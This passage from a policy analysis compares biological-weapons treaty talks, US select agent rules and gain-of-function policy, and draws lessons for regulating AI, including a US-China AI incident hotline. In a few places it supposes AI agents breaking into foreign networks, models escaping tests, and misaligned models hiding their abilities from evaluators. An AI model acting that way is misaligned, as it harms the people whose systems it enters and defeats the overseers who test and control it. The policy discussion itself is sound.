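Purpose is hard to judge. That September, *The New York Times* reported that American agencies had been running secret defence projects, including a plan to reproduce a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had made and test the American vaccine against it. The government considered this legal because the purpose was protective. If inspectors had found the same project in a hostile country, American officials would probably have called it a weapons programme.

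In December, a few weeks after the anthrax letters, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. The conference broke up in anger, and the members have not negotiated a full inspection system since.

The American case was strong against routine visits, which depend on inspectors recognising a hostile purpose in an ordinary-looking laboratory, but much weaker against investigating outbreaks. Meselson's team needed no trade secrets and never entered Compound 19, because they could get their evidence from families, a cemetery and an airport's weather records. Members could have kept outbreak investigations and dropped the rest of the protocol, although a government with something to hide would still have tried to keep investigators out of the affected city.

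### The talks in 2026

The members are now trying again, more modestly, through a working group that has spent four years preparing recommendations for a review conference in 2027. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists seven subjects, including compliance and verification, national laws, and help for a country under biological attack. At the session in August, delegates made progress on a body that would follow developments in science and technology, but they remained deeply divided over transfer controls. Some countries want easier access to biological materials and expertise for peaceful purposes, while others want to keep the right to refuse exports that might help someone build a weapon.

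Five negotiating days remained after the August session. On 7 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the working group in a video message that the treaty still had no way to verify compliance and no permanent scientific body, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). He also warned that AI was making it easier to get the means to develop biological weapons.

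Even if the group recommends a scientific body, that body would mostly study what new technology makes possible, and it wouldn't necessarily have the power to send investigators to the site of another leak like the one at Sverdlovsk.

### A hotline for AI incidents

A treaty against hostile uses of AI would have the same difficulty with judging purpose, and probably a worse one. An inspector can at least weigh tonnes of growth medium. A model that finds weaknesses in software can be used to defend a hospital or to attack one, without any change that an inspector could weigh or count. Rival governments may find it easier to start with accidents.

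US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026 and proposed that their countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Sedensky (2026) reported in *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* that Bessent wanted the world's two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency".

Within a week, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for such incidents and hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term.

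Neither statement defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which events would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to disclose. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that in mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

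One advantage of the vagueness is that neither side has to establish intent before it calls. A good precedent is the 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could lead to war. Because the agreement covered unexplained incidents, an officer could call without knowing whether the cause was a fault, a mutiny or something else. An AI agreement should probably cover them too.

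Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into the network of a Chinese electricity supplier. The supplier's engineers would see an attack from the United States. OpenAI and Hugging Face took days to work out what had happened between them, even though they had no quarrel. A call within the first hour, with instructions for shutting the agent out, might keep a Chinese general from ordering a response.

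Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks such a channel can work even if the governments don't trust each other, because they only need to recognise that both are vulnerable. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes him supporting named contacts, an agreed way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures.

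In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts to explain. A telephone line is little use if officials on the other side are afraid to answer before their leaders have decided what to say.

Another researcher they interviewed, Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, doubts that the governments will use the channel effectively. Lim and Kok also point out that it excludes private companies. This may be the biggest practical problem, because companies run the models and a government can't warn anyone about an accident it hasn't heard of. OpenAI took almost three months to tell even Australia, an American ally, about the Medicare breach. A hotline to Beijing would need a domestic law requiring companies to quickly report to Washington first.

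### Accidents, trade and the military

The two governments have kept some of their hardest disputes out of the channel. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the September proposal left out American controls on chip exports. This was sensible, because arguments over transfers have long held up the Biological Weapons Convention. Trump and Xi were friendly when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but they left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

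But the separation is incomplete. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the first AI dialogue took place under the two countries' mechanism for economic and trade consultations. If a tariff dispute suspended those consultations, the AI talks might stop too. The hotline should have its own staff and stay open whether or not the talks continue.

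China and the United States also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). That could leave two communication lines for the same event. If an AI agent disrupted a military satellite, a duty officer might not know whether to treat it as an AI incident or a military crisis. The simplest solution is to let either line accept any report and pass it on.

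### What an accident report gives away

Reporting an accident can reveal a country's capabilities to its rival. If an unreleased American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank's network, Beijing would learn from an honest report that the model existed, roughly how well it could hack, and that its developer had failed to contain it. If the report explained how the model got in, Chinese hackers could use the same method against other banks. American officials are unlikely to volunteer technical details, since they already accuse Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their outputs.

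The Sverdlovsk leak is the best evidence for this objection. The Soviet Union could not admit the leak without admitting what it kept at Compound 19, so it lied for 13 years. Other countries most need to know about accidents in secret programmes, which the governments responsible have the strongest reason to hide.

A report could be limited to what the victim needs, such as the time, the systems affected and a way to stop the agent, and leave out how the developer built or tested it. Governments accepted something like this for nuclear power in 1986, after the Soviet Union kept quiet about the Chernobyl disaster until Swedish instruments detected the radiation. Under the convention they signed that September, a country must tell its neighbours about a reactor accident that could affect them, including when and where it happened and what radioactive material has escaped.

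The value of secrecy depends on what the other side can already see. Once a bank has found an intruder, a government's silence hides only whose agent it was. The government may then decide that being blamed for an attack is worse than revealing a little about a model. It has no such reason to report an accident that never left its own laboratories. The two governments will therefore probably use the channel to send some urgent warnings but report almost no near misses, which would make it more useful for preventing a war than for helping either country learn to build safer models.

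Bessent has more ambitious plans. On 10 November he said he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said nobody should have illusions about their differences. The two countries could share some testing methods without describing particular models, although a test for dangerous hacking abilities also reveals what its designers worry about.

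A government could also abuse the channel by calling a failed spying operation an accident. The victim could check whether the instructions for stopping the agent worked, but that wouldn't prove it was an accident, because a spy agency would also know how to stop its own agent. The excuse might work once or twice, but nobody would believe it if every accident hit the same navy.

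## The select agent rules as security and safety in one program

Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the American select agent rules have a list of organisms and a team of inspectors. Congress created the rules to keep dangerous pathogens from terrorists, but staff at the laboratories they cover had long worried mainly about infection, and the same inspectors now check for both risks. The program is the closest thing in biology to a single institution for accidents and misuse, although it covers only the pathogens and toxins on its list.

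### From mail-order plague to FBI checks

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with some training in microbiology and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, which supplies microbes to laboratories. He used forged letterhead to pass off his home as a laboratory. When he called to complain about slow delivery, staff became suspicious and alerted the CDC. Police found the vials, unopened, in his car's glove compartment. No law barred him from acquiring plague, so Harris pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

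Morse (2015) tells this story in *Pathogen Security* and describes the laws that followed. He worked at CDC and co-chaired the committee that designed the first rules, so he is well informed but not neutral. Federal regulations already restricted who could have dangerous plant and livestock pathogens, but no similar rules covered human pathogens. In April 1996 Congress told the health department to draw up a list of select agents and control their transfer. From April 1997, any laboratory that shipped or received a listed agent had to register with CDC. The regulation also incorporated the standard American biosafety manual, so the rules covered safety from the start.

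A laboratory that already had anthrax and never sent it anywhere didn't need to register. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the FBI asked CDC which laboratories had the strain in the letters, and CDC could name only those that had shipped or received it since 1997.

Congress responded with two laws. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime to possess a biological agent without a peaceful justification, punishable by up to ten years in prison. It also barred certain "restricted persons", including fugitives, users of illegal drugs and anyone convicted of a serious crime, from having select agents. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of June 2002 required registration for possession and use as well as transfer, introduced FBI checks and inspections, and extended the scheme to agents that threaten crops and livestock. The Congressional Research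 Service notes that many American biosafety and biosecurity policies were responses to particular events, as these two laws were.

In 2008 the FBI blamed the letters on Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory in Maryland, who died before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academies committee later concluded that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the new checks would not have stopped him, because he needed anthrax for his job and kept that job for years after the checks began.

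In 2010 President Obama ordered stricter security for the agents best suited to an attack, and a federal panel chose 13 for this "Tier 1" group. Laboratories that hold them must assess each person's suitability before granting access and continue to assess it afterwards. They must also put three physical barriers around the agents and train staff each year to recognise and report suspicious behaviour by colleagues.

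### How a laboratory gets permission

A university that wants to study plague applies to the CDC. A laboratory that wants to study an agent that threatens both people and animals can apply to either the CDC or the Department of Agriculture. The university appoints an official responsible for compliance and lists the agents, the people who will have access, the rooms and the planned work. The FBI checks each person's records. Inspectors then visit, and the university receives a certificate if it meets the requirements.

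Approval can be slow. Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) interviewed three former CDC officials about the program for *Catching bugs*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). One official, who now helps run a high-containment laboratory, said a researcher there was facing a year's wait. One of the seven applications that the Federal Select Agent Program approved in 2024 dated from 2019, according to the program's annual report for that year.

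A laboratory normally has to renew its registration at least every three years. In between, inspectors can arrive without warning to examine the building, read documents and interview staff. The table shows which risk each requirement mainly addresses.

| Requirement | Main purpose |
|---|---|
| FBI records check, repeated every three years | Security |
| Security plan and inventory of agents | Security, though an inventory also reveals mistakes |
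| Biosafety plan | Safety |
| Medical program for people who work with Tier 1 agents | Safety |
| Training and incident response plan | Both |
| Permission before certain experiments, such as making an agent resistant to a drug | Both, because resistance makes an outbreak harder to treat whatever caused it |
| Immediate report of any theft, loss or release | Both |

A laboratory that breaks the rules may have to follow a correction plan, lose its registration temporarily or permanently, or pay a fine. The program refers possible crimes to the FBI, so even this combined regulator leaves criminal investigation to law enforcement. In 2024 it carried out 196 inspections, suspended no registrations and referred 14 matters to the FBI. Nine of these were losses, and the others included a trespasser and a suspicious email.

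### Thirty missing vials in Texas

Schulman worried that people would stop talking openly about mistakes if the two missions were combined. Scientists often cite the case of Thomas Butler, who led the infectious disease division at Texas Tech University's medical school and had brought back plague samples from patients in Tanzania. On 13 January 2003 he reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory. FBI agents arrived within hours. About 60 investigators joined the search, according to *Report of missing plague specimens in Texas was false alarm*, a contemporary account from CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota.

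Nobody had stolen the vials. Butler told the investigators that he had destroyed them by accident. He called it a "misjudgment" not to have told the university's safety officer the truth, and said he had known the public was in no danger.

Prosecutors first charged Butler with 15 offences, including smuggling plague and lying to the FBI. They later added 54 more, many about money. According to the Fifth Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *United States v. Butler* (2005), two drug companies had been paying him directly half the fees for clinical studies, apparently without the university's knowledge. He reported the missing vials four days after the university told him in a letter that it was investigating further.

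In December 2003 the jury convicted Butler on 47 of the 69 counts. Forty-four of the convictions concerned his contracts, and the other three concerned a shipment of plague he had sent to Tanzania without following the rules on exports and hazardous cargo. The jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI. The judge sentenced him to two years in prison.

None of the original charges against Butler came from the select agent rules. The Scientist's *Of Cuffs and Custodians* points out that they took effect in February 2003, after he had made his report. A separate accident agency would not have helped him much, because a report of missing plague vials would have gone to the security agency and most of his convictions had nothing to do with plague.

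Other scientists may not have followed these distinctions. They saw a colleague in handcuffs on television after he had reported a problem in his laboratory. The presidents of the National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine wrote to the Attorney General in Butler's defence, and four Nobel laureates issued a statement. *In Support of Thomas C. Butler*, by the Federation of American Scientists, called the prosecution "grossly disproportionate" to the alleged offences, without claiming to know what he had done. At his sentencing, Butler said he had never imagined that reporting missing vials would lead to a criminal trial.

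Beyond such reactions, there is little evidence that the case stopped anyone else from reporting, and the best of it comes from surveys. *Survey Finds Biodefense Researcher Anxiety* (Sutton, 2009) found that researchers across the country were very anxious about accidentally breaking the select agent rules and about what this would do to their careers. In an earlier pilot survey in five states, researchers worried more about breaking the rules than about being hurt or killed by the pathogens. That could make a laboratory less safe if people pay more attention to paperwork than to handling the pathogens safely.

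But researchers who fear breaking a rule may still report accidents, and the surveys can't separate the effect of Butler's trial from that of the rules themselves. And according to Morse, 93.4% of the researchers in Sutton's survey thought the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the FBI check as the most effective part of the program.

The low use of the program's confidential hotlines may be a better sign of distrust. The inspectors general of the two departments run the hotlines, which have received no more than five reports a year about select agents since 2015. The program also refers laboratories to the health department's inspector general for possible fines. The FAA avoided this overlap by asking NASA to collect pilots' reports. The low number of reports could mean that laboratories have few problems, or that scientists don't want to confide in an office that can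 punish their employer.

### What the rules did to research

In 2010, Dias and three colleagues published the most careful study of the program's effect on research. They compared papers on anthrax and Ebola, both select agents, from before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002. As a control they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that isn't on the list. They excluded papers that the rules wouldn't affect, such as reviews, and counted the papers published per million dollars of American research funding. They also tracked who wrote the papers and with whom.

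| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 |
| *Klebsiella*, the control | 26 | 17 |

Dias and colleagues concluded that select agent research had become two to five times as expensive. Part of the increase seems to reflect a general rise in research costs, since the control also became about one and a half times as expensive. If anthrax and Ebola research were equally affected by that rise, their costs grew by a further factor of nearly four for anthrax but only about one and a half for Ebola.

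The Scientist's headline, *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, is stronger than these figures support. After 2002, more papers on anthrax and Ebola appeared, more institutions took part, and new scientists entered the field, although many soon left. Collaboration with foreign researchers declined for some anthrax work but grew for Ebola. Researchers who spoke to Dias's team by telephone complained of paperwork and slow transfers of samples, but most thought there was more collaboration than before.

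The main difficulty is that funding rose sharply at the same time as the rules came in. A sudden rise in funding may lower output per dollar whatever the rules are. The type of research may also have changed, and Morse notes that the study didn't account for this or for the cost of animal experiments in high-containment laboratories. A vaccine trial in monkeys costs much more than an experiment in a dish, and each might produce one paper. *Klebsiella* is a poor control because it had no comparable rise in funding.

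Other evidence suggests that the rules did impose some costs. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select agent researchers said they had spent research funds on security upgrades that the rules required. But none of these studies compares the combined program with separate ones. Two separate agencies might have required the same locks and biosafety cabinets, and each might have sent its own inspectors.

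The number of laboratories has also fallen. Morse counted more than 400 registered facilities and over 13,000 approved people at the end of 2012, compared with 230 facilities and 8,902 people at the end of 2024. Burdensome rules may have driven some laboratories away, although the three that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents. A smaller field may produce less useful research, but it also has fewer opportunities for theft or accident.

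### Live anthrax by courier

In June 2014, staff in a high-containment CDC laboratory in Atlanta tried to kill anthrax bacteria with a chemical treatment that nobody had properly tested for that purpose. They sent the samples to colleagues in laboratories with fewer precautions. About a week later, someone noticed bacteria growing on a test plate. CDC monitored dozens of employees who might have inhaled spores and offered them antibiotics. None became ill. Later that year, after this and other accidents, the government paused funding for some gain-of-function research.

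A larger failure came to light in May 2015, when a private laboratory in Maryland grew live anthrax from a sample that was supposed to be dead. The sample came from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah. Staff there used radiation to kill anthrax spores and then tested a portion to see whether anything would grow. Some spores survived, and the tests missed them. Dugway had been sending such samples by courier for more than ten years. They reached almost 200 laboratories, in every state and several other countries, though again nobody fell ill.

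Both incidents were accidents, but the Dugway shipments also bypassed the security rules. The program doesn't regulate dead anthrax, so the laboratories that received these supposedly dead samples needed neither registration nor FBI checks. Anyone there who might have wanted to misuse anthrax therefore had access to live spores, though nobody there knew they were live. An agency concerned only with theft would have had little reason to check how the Army killed its spores.

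This is a good argument for covering both risks together, but the combined program did not prevent the shipments. It did not require laboratories to prove that their methods of killing agents worked, or to keep records of each batch, until afterwards.

In 2017 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the program's oversight was not fully independent, because CDC and the Department of Agriculture both run laboratories that the program regulates. The department leads inspections of CDC's laboratories to reduce this conflict, but the program had not formally assessed the risks of the arrangement. Separating accidents from misuse wouldn't solve this problem, because two divisions inside CDC would still be inspecting CDC.

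GAO also found that inspectors might not be focusing on the most dangerous activities, partly because the program had never formally identified them. Scientists and other experts told GAO that inspectors spent too much time counting vials and checking inventories, which left less time for other aspects of safety and security. This looks like crowding out, in which an agency neglects one mission for another that is easier to measure. But the evidence is only moderately strong, because some of it came from people who are subject to the inspections.

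Counting vials may not do much for security either. Bacteria multiply, so an insider doesn't have to remove a whole vial. If the FBI was right about Ivins, he took his spores from a flask he was in charge of, and counting containers would not have revealed it.

The program published a strategic plan in 2018. It also measures how quickly it sends inspection reports to laboratories, most recently for 2025 (Federal Select Agent Program, 2026). Prompt reports help laboratories fix problems sooner, but a report can be prompt even if the inspectors were looking for the wrong problems.

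### Why the counts can't settle it

The Federal Select Agent Program's *Report to Congress* (2021) explains that any laboratory that discovers a theft, loss or release of a select agent must report it immediately, and that the two departments must send the totals to Congress every year. From 2004 to 2010, laboratories reported 639 releases, 88 losses and no thefts. In 2024, the latest year with figures, they reported 273 releases, nine losses and no thefts.

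A "release" usually means that an agent got past the equipment meant to contain it or that a worker was exposed to it, for example through a needle injury or an animal bite. None of the releases in 2024 made anyone ill. Eight of the nine losses were record-keeping errors, such as using or destroying a sample without updating the inventory, and in the ninth case the laboratory found the missing material. In the earlier period, investigators confirmed only one of the 88 losses, a fungus that had disappeared in the post, and the FBI concluded that a shipping company had destroyed it.

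These reports are the best feature of the combined program. A technician who can't find a vial uses the same form whether she suspects theft or a miscount. She doesn't have to guess anyone's intent, because "loss" means only that the laboratory can't account for the material. The program tells the FBI about every loss, while safety specialists can follow up releases. This system is close to sorting incidents by effect, and it has worked for about twenty years.

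Supporters can also argue that thefts are rare because the rules work. In more than half of the known cases in which criminals or terrorists acquired biological agents, they bought them from a supplier or stole them, according to research that Morse cites. The program makes both harder. But there are no comparable figures from before the 2002 law, so nobody knows how many thefts there would have been without it. Thefts may always have been rare, or the rules may have deterred a few thieves who would have caused a disaster. Any count of thefts also leaves out those that nobody detected.

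The release figures are just as hard to interpret. Reports rose from an average of 91 a year in 2004–2010 to 273 in 2024, while the number of registered laboratories fell. Work may have become more dangerous, or people may have become more willing to report. Reports from unregistered laboratories, such as those in hospitals, may also explain the rise, since they made up 190 of the 273 in 2024. In a typical case, a hospital technician handles a patient's sample on an open bench and later learns that it contained a select agent.

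These laboratories, which the program requires to file reports but doesn't routinely inspect, accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment after a release. The rules concentrate on laboratories that keep dangerous agents, which makes sense for preventing theft, but a program designed around accidents would probably pay more attention to hospitals.

The program's annual report states that since 2003, select agent work in regulated laboratories has killed no laboratory workers and made no member of the public ill. That record is reassuring, but it covers only work with agents on the program's list. In 2009 a researcher at the University of Chicago died after being infected with a weakened strain of plague. The program had excluded such strains from its rules because they seemed too weak to be a serious threat.

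Comparing the United States with other countries would be more informative than another year of American figures. Germany passed no new biosecurity law after 2001 and relied on biosafety laws that go back to 1900. These laws cover more agents than the American list and require something like a security clearance for work with the most dangerous ones. If Germany has had as few thefts as the United States and no more accidents, a country may not need a separate security law to control misuse.

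### What IAPS recommends for AI

Anderson-Samways and Acharya think the program has made Americans safer and offers a partial model for AI. They favour a licence for high-risk AI work that would apply during development as well as after release, whereas the MONITOR Act would require one only for release. Someone could steal a dangerous model before its developer released it, and a misaligned model might cause harm during training. This is their most convincing recommendation, because laboratories likewise have to secure anthrax while they are still studying it.

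They also conclude that the government can employ capable inspectors if it trains them continuously and lets outside experts advise them. Hiring would be harder for AI, because the government would have to compete with salaries at the companies it inspects.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya mainly criticize the program for relying on checklists. A checklist works well when everyone knows the danger and the right precaution, and it helps even experts remember every step. But the program covers pathogens already known to be dangerous, and may miss one that a laboratory could make more dangerous. Canada has a list too, but it also requires laboratories doing other potentially dangerous work to assess the risks and obtain a licence. They want AI regulation to combine checklists with risk assessment in the same way. Where nobody can assess a risk reliably, they suggest slowing or pausing development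 until someone can.

The evidence is weaker than the recommendations imply. The program suspended or revoked ten registrations between 2003 and 2016, when about 300 laboratories were registered. From 2014 to 2021, it refused eight of the 20 experiments that needed special permission. These figures show that the regulator is willing to deny or withdraw permission, but not that it prevented an outbreak or an attack. All three officials who praised the registration process had worked with the program. Anderson-Samways and Acharya acknowledge that some of their lessons come from general arguments about regulation rather than the program's record.

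### Whether AI could have a list

A list makes it easy for a laboratory to know its duties, and it suits agents like anthrax, which are dangerous in every laboratory and will remain so. The government reviews the list at least every two years, which is slow even for biology. It added the SARS virus in 2013, ten years after the epidemic. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a 2026 legal paper, also finds the list too narrow for synthetic DNA because it covers only whole genomes, not shorter sequences of concern.

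General-purpose AI models would be much harder to list. A regulator could name particular models, but they change too often for such a list to stay accurate, and a model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous when it controls a computer. The regulator could also list every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, as the FRONTIER Act would. Developers can calculate this amount before training begins, but it is only a rough guide to danger.

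A list of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out serious cyberattacks, would be closer to the real concern. The European code and OpenAI's framework already work roughly this way. But while a microbiologist usually knows which organism she has ordered, a developer has to test a model to find out what it can do, and a misaligned model might hide some of its abilities. Developers would know from the list what to test for, but not which models were safe.

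Lists could still work for narrower subjects. A regulator could list specialised biological models, or keep a register of everyone with access to the weights of the most capable unreleased models. It could also copy the program's short list of experiments that need permission. For AI, that list might include letting a model train its successor without human supervision. A developer would know when it was carrying out a listed activity, so the regulator wouldn't have to measure the danger of every model first.

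The reporting form would be easier to copy than the list of agents. Developers could use one form for stolen weights, copies they can't account for and models that escape from a test. They would send it immediately, whether or not they knew the cause or anyone had been hurt. California's law doesn't require that for stolen weights. The form could go first to an office with no power to fine developers, an arrangement the select agent program has never tried.

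## Gain-of-function research and its overlapping reviews

The select agent rules are less suited to experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous, the disputed kind of gain-of-function research. Scientists do these experiments to learn which animal viruses might start a pandemic, or how soon a drug will stop working. The altered pathogen could escape, and someone who read the published results could copy it. American officials first treated this work as a misuse problem, began worrying about accidents some years later, and tried to cover both risks with one policy in 2024.

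### The bird flu papers

In 2004 a National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually known as the Fink report. It named seven kinds of experiment, such as making a vaccine useless or helping a pathogen spread, that deserved extra review because terrorists might use the results. The committee wanted local biosafety committees, which already applied the NIH Guidelines, to review these experiments first. Each university would then have had one committee reviewing research for the risks of both accidents and misuse.

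The government didn't do that, but it did create the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which the Fink report had also recommended in a slightly different form. The board defined dual-use research of concern as work whose results others could directly misapply to threaten public health or security. Under that definition, work on a virus that might escape the lab by accident didn't count unless someone might also misuse its results.

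The board's hardest case came in 2011. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each made a form of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. In December the board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that would let a reader repeat the work. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers, it voted to support publishing both, unanimously for Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared that year.

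This argument was mostly about who might read the research. But the viruses already existed, and cutting a paragraph from a journal would not keep them contained. Yandell recounts in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that flu researchers had voluntarily stopped the work in January 2012 and did not resume for a year. By then some scientists were asking whether anyone should make such viruses at all.

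Estimates of the danger differed enormously. In 2014 two public health researchers, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, put the chance that such work would start a pandemic at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 per laboratory per year. Fouchier calculated that an infection in his own laboratory would spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby had based their estimate on the general record of laboratory infections, which Fouchier thought was of little use for judging the risk at a purpose-built laboratory with vaccinated staff.

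In the summer of 2014, besides the anthrax incident in Atlanta, CDC disclosed that it had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom near Washington. These accidents at other labs led the White House to pause funding that October for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. NIH stopped 21 projects and later let ten resume.

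Meanwhile, the government had been writing separate rules about misuse. A 2012 policy required funding agencies to look for dual-use research among their projects, and a 2014 policy gave universities a similar duty. By the end of 2014, a researcher who wanted to alter H5N1 could need a biosafety review under the NIH Guidelines, a dual-use review, clearance under the select agent rules, and an exemption from the pause.

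| Policy | Work covered | Main risk | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use policies, 2012 and 2014 | Seven kinds of experiment with 15 listed pathogens and toxins | Misuse | Funding agencies, and later universities too |
| Funding pause, 2014 | Certain experiments with influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Accidents | NIH |
| Framework for enhanced pathogens, 2017 | Making a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible or harmful | Both | The funding agency, on advice from a panel in the health department |
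| Joint policy, 2024 | Both earlier kinds of work, with many more pathogens | Both | Universities and funding agencies, with departmental review for the riskiest work |
| Policy for stopping high-risk research, 2026 | Seven outcomes, with any pathogen | Both | Funding agencies, on advice from one review body, but with some work banned outright |

### Two risks, two calculations

During the pause, NIH paid a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research. The final report came out in 2016 and ran to more than 1,000 pages. Gryphon analysed accidents and misuse separately because the evidence about them was so different.

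Gryphon could treat an accident as a chain of events in which someone pricks a finger or equipment fails, the infected worker passes the virus on or doesn't, and the outbreak dies out or spreads. It modeled this chain for natural and altered viruses and compared the results. It estimated that American laboratories working on these viruses would have an infected worker roughly every three to nine years, and that very few of these infections would start a wider outbreak.

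The same method wouldn't work for misuse, because nobody knows how often to expect an attack. Gryphon instead asked how often an attack would have to happen to be as dangerous as the accidents. It found that the two risks would be roughly equal if someone secretly infected members of the public with a laboratory virus about once every 50 to 200 years. An attack can be much rarer than an accident and still matter as much, because someone infected in secret would go to work as usual, while a laboratory worker with a fever knows what it might be and can stay at home.

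This is a sensible way to compare the two risks without claiming to know how often attacks would happen, but it leaves that estimate, the hardest judgment, to the reader. A laboratory insider probably sent the anthrax letters, which might suggest that one attack in 50 years is realistic. But anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, and a terrorist who used a pandemic virus would endanger his own side.

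The accident figures have problems too. Gryphon found so little data on how often people make mistakes in laboratories that it borrowed error rates from other industries. Most of its results were also relative. If an altered virus is ten times as dangerous as the natural one, a funding agency still needs to know how dangerous the natural one was to decide whether the experiment is worth doing. NIH, which funds this research, also paid for the study.

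The advisory board used Gryphon's work to conclude that only a small part of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. This led to the framework of December 2017, which ended the pause. Klotz and Koblentz, two arms control experts, saw it as the end of six years of debate over H5N1 and thought its principles reasonable, though they wanted a stronger review process. The government had measured safety and security risks separately, but under the framework a panel in the health department weighed both together before the department funded an experiment.

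The panel reviewed only a handful of projects. Before it reviewed an experiment, NIH had to decide that the work could be "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more dangerous pandemic pathogen. In 2023, GAO found that the department had never defined that phrase.

### Joining the policies

Pannu, Palmer, Lipsitch, Inglesby and two colleagues called for a policy reset in *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens* (2022). In May 2024, the White House published a policy that merged the dual-use rules with the framework for enhanced pathogens. The policy followed public concern about American-funded work in Wuhan, where scientists had altered bat viruses distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19. It covered more studies than the earlier rules but was narrower than a proposal from the previous year, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls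 rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in *The New York Times* that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus. He found it much clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public wouldn't get detailed information about the risky experiments. University staff who had to apply it were less happy, and many found its wording ambiguous.

On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research", so nobody found out how well the policy worked. The order halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. Lipsitch cautiously supported tighter rules, but the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that several experts thought the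 order was vague and too broad.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. The government released it on 28 July.

### The July 2026 policy

The new policy bans federal funding for research with a biological agent that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, if it could also have significant negative consequences for society. In plain words, the outcomes are:

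1. making the agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms (hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's usual molecules)
2. weakening useful immunity to the agent, or a vaccine against it
3. making it resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it infects
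6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or recreating an agent that is extinct or that people have eradicated

The list is nearly the same as the one in the 2012 dual-use policy, which applied to 15 pathogens and toxins and led to a review. The list now applies to any pathogen and leads to a ban. The definition of "significant negative societal consequences" covers both risks, since it includes the uncontrolled spread of an agent and "an information hazard", meaning knowledge that others could use to do harm.

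"Potential" dangerous research, the category below the banned one, could plausibly lead to one of the outcomes. An agency can fund it only after a new independent third-party body has checked that the work won't fall into the banned category. A single body will serve the whole government, with experts in subjects that include biosafety, biosecurity, medicine, cybersecurity and law enforcement. The agencies have to publish its members' names.

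Scientists are the first to classify their own experiments. Suppose a researcher wants to grow tuberculosis bacteria with a new antibiotic to see how quickly they become resistant, which developers need to know before they spend years on the drug. Before she applies for a federal grant, she must state in writing whether the experiment is dangerous gain-of-function research, potentially dangerous or neither.

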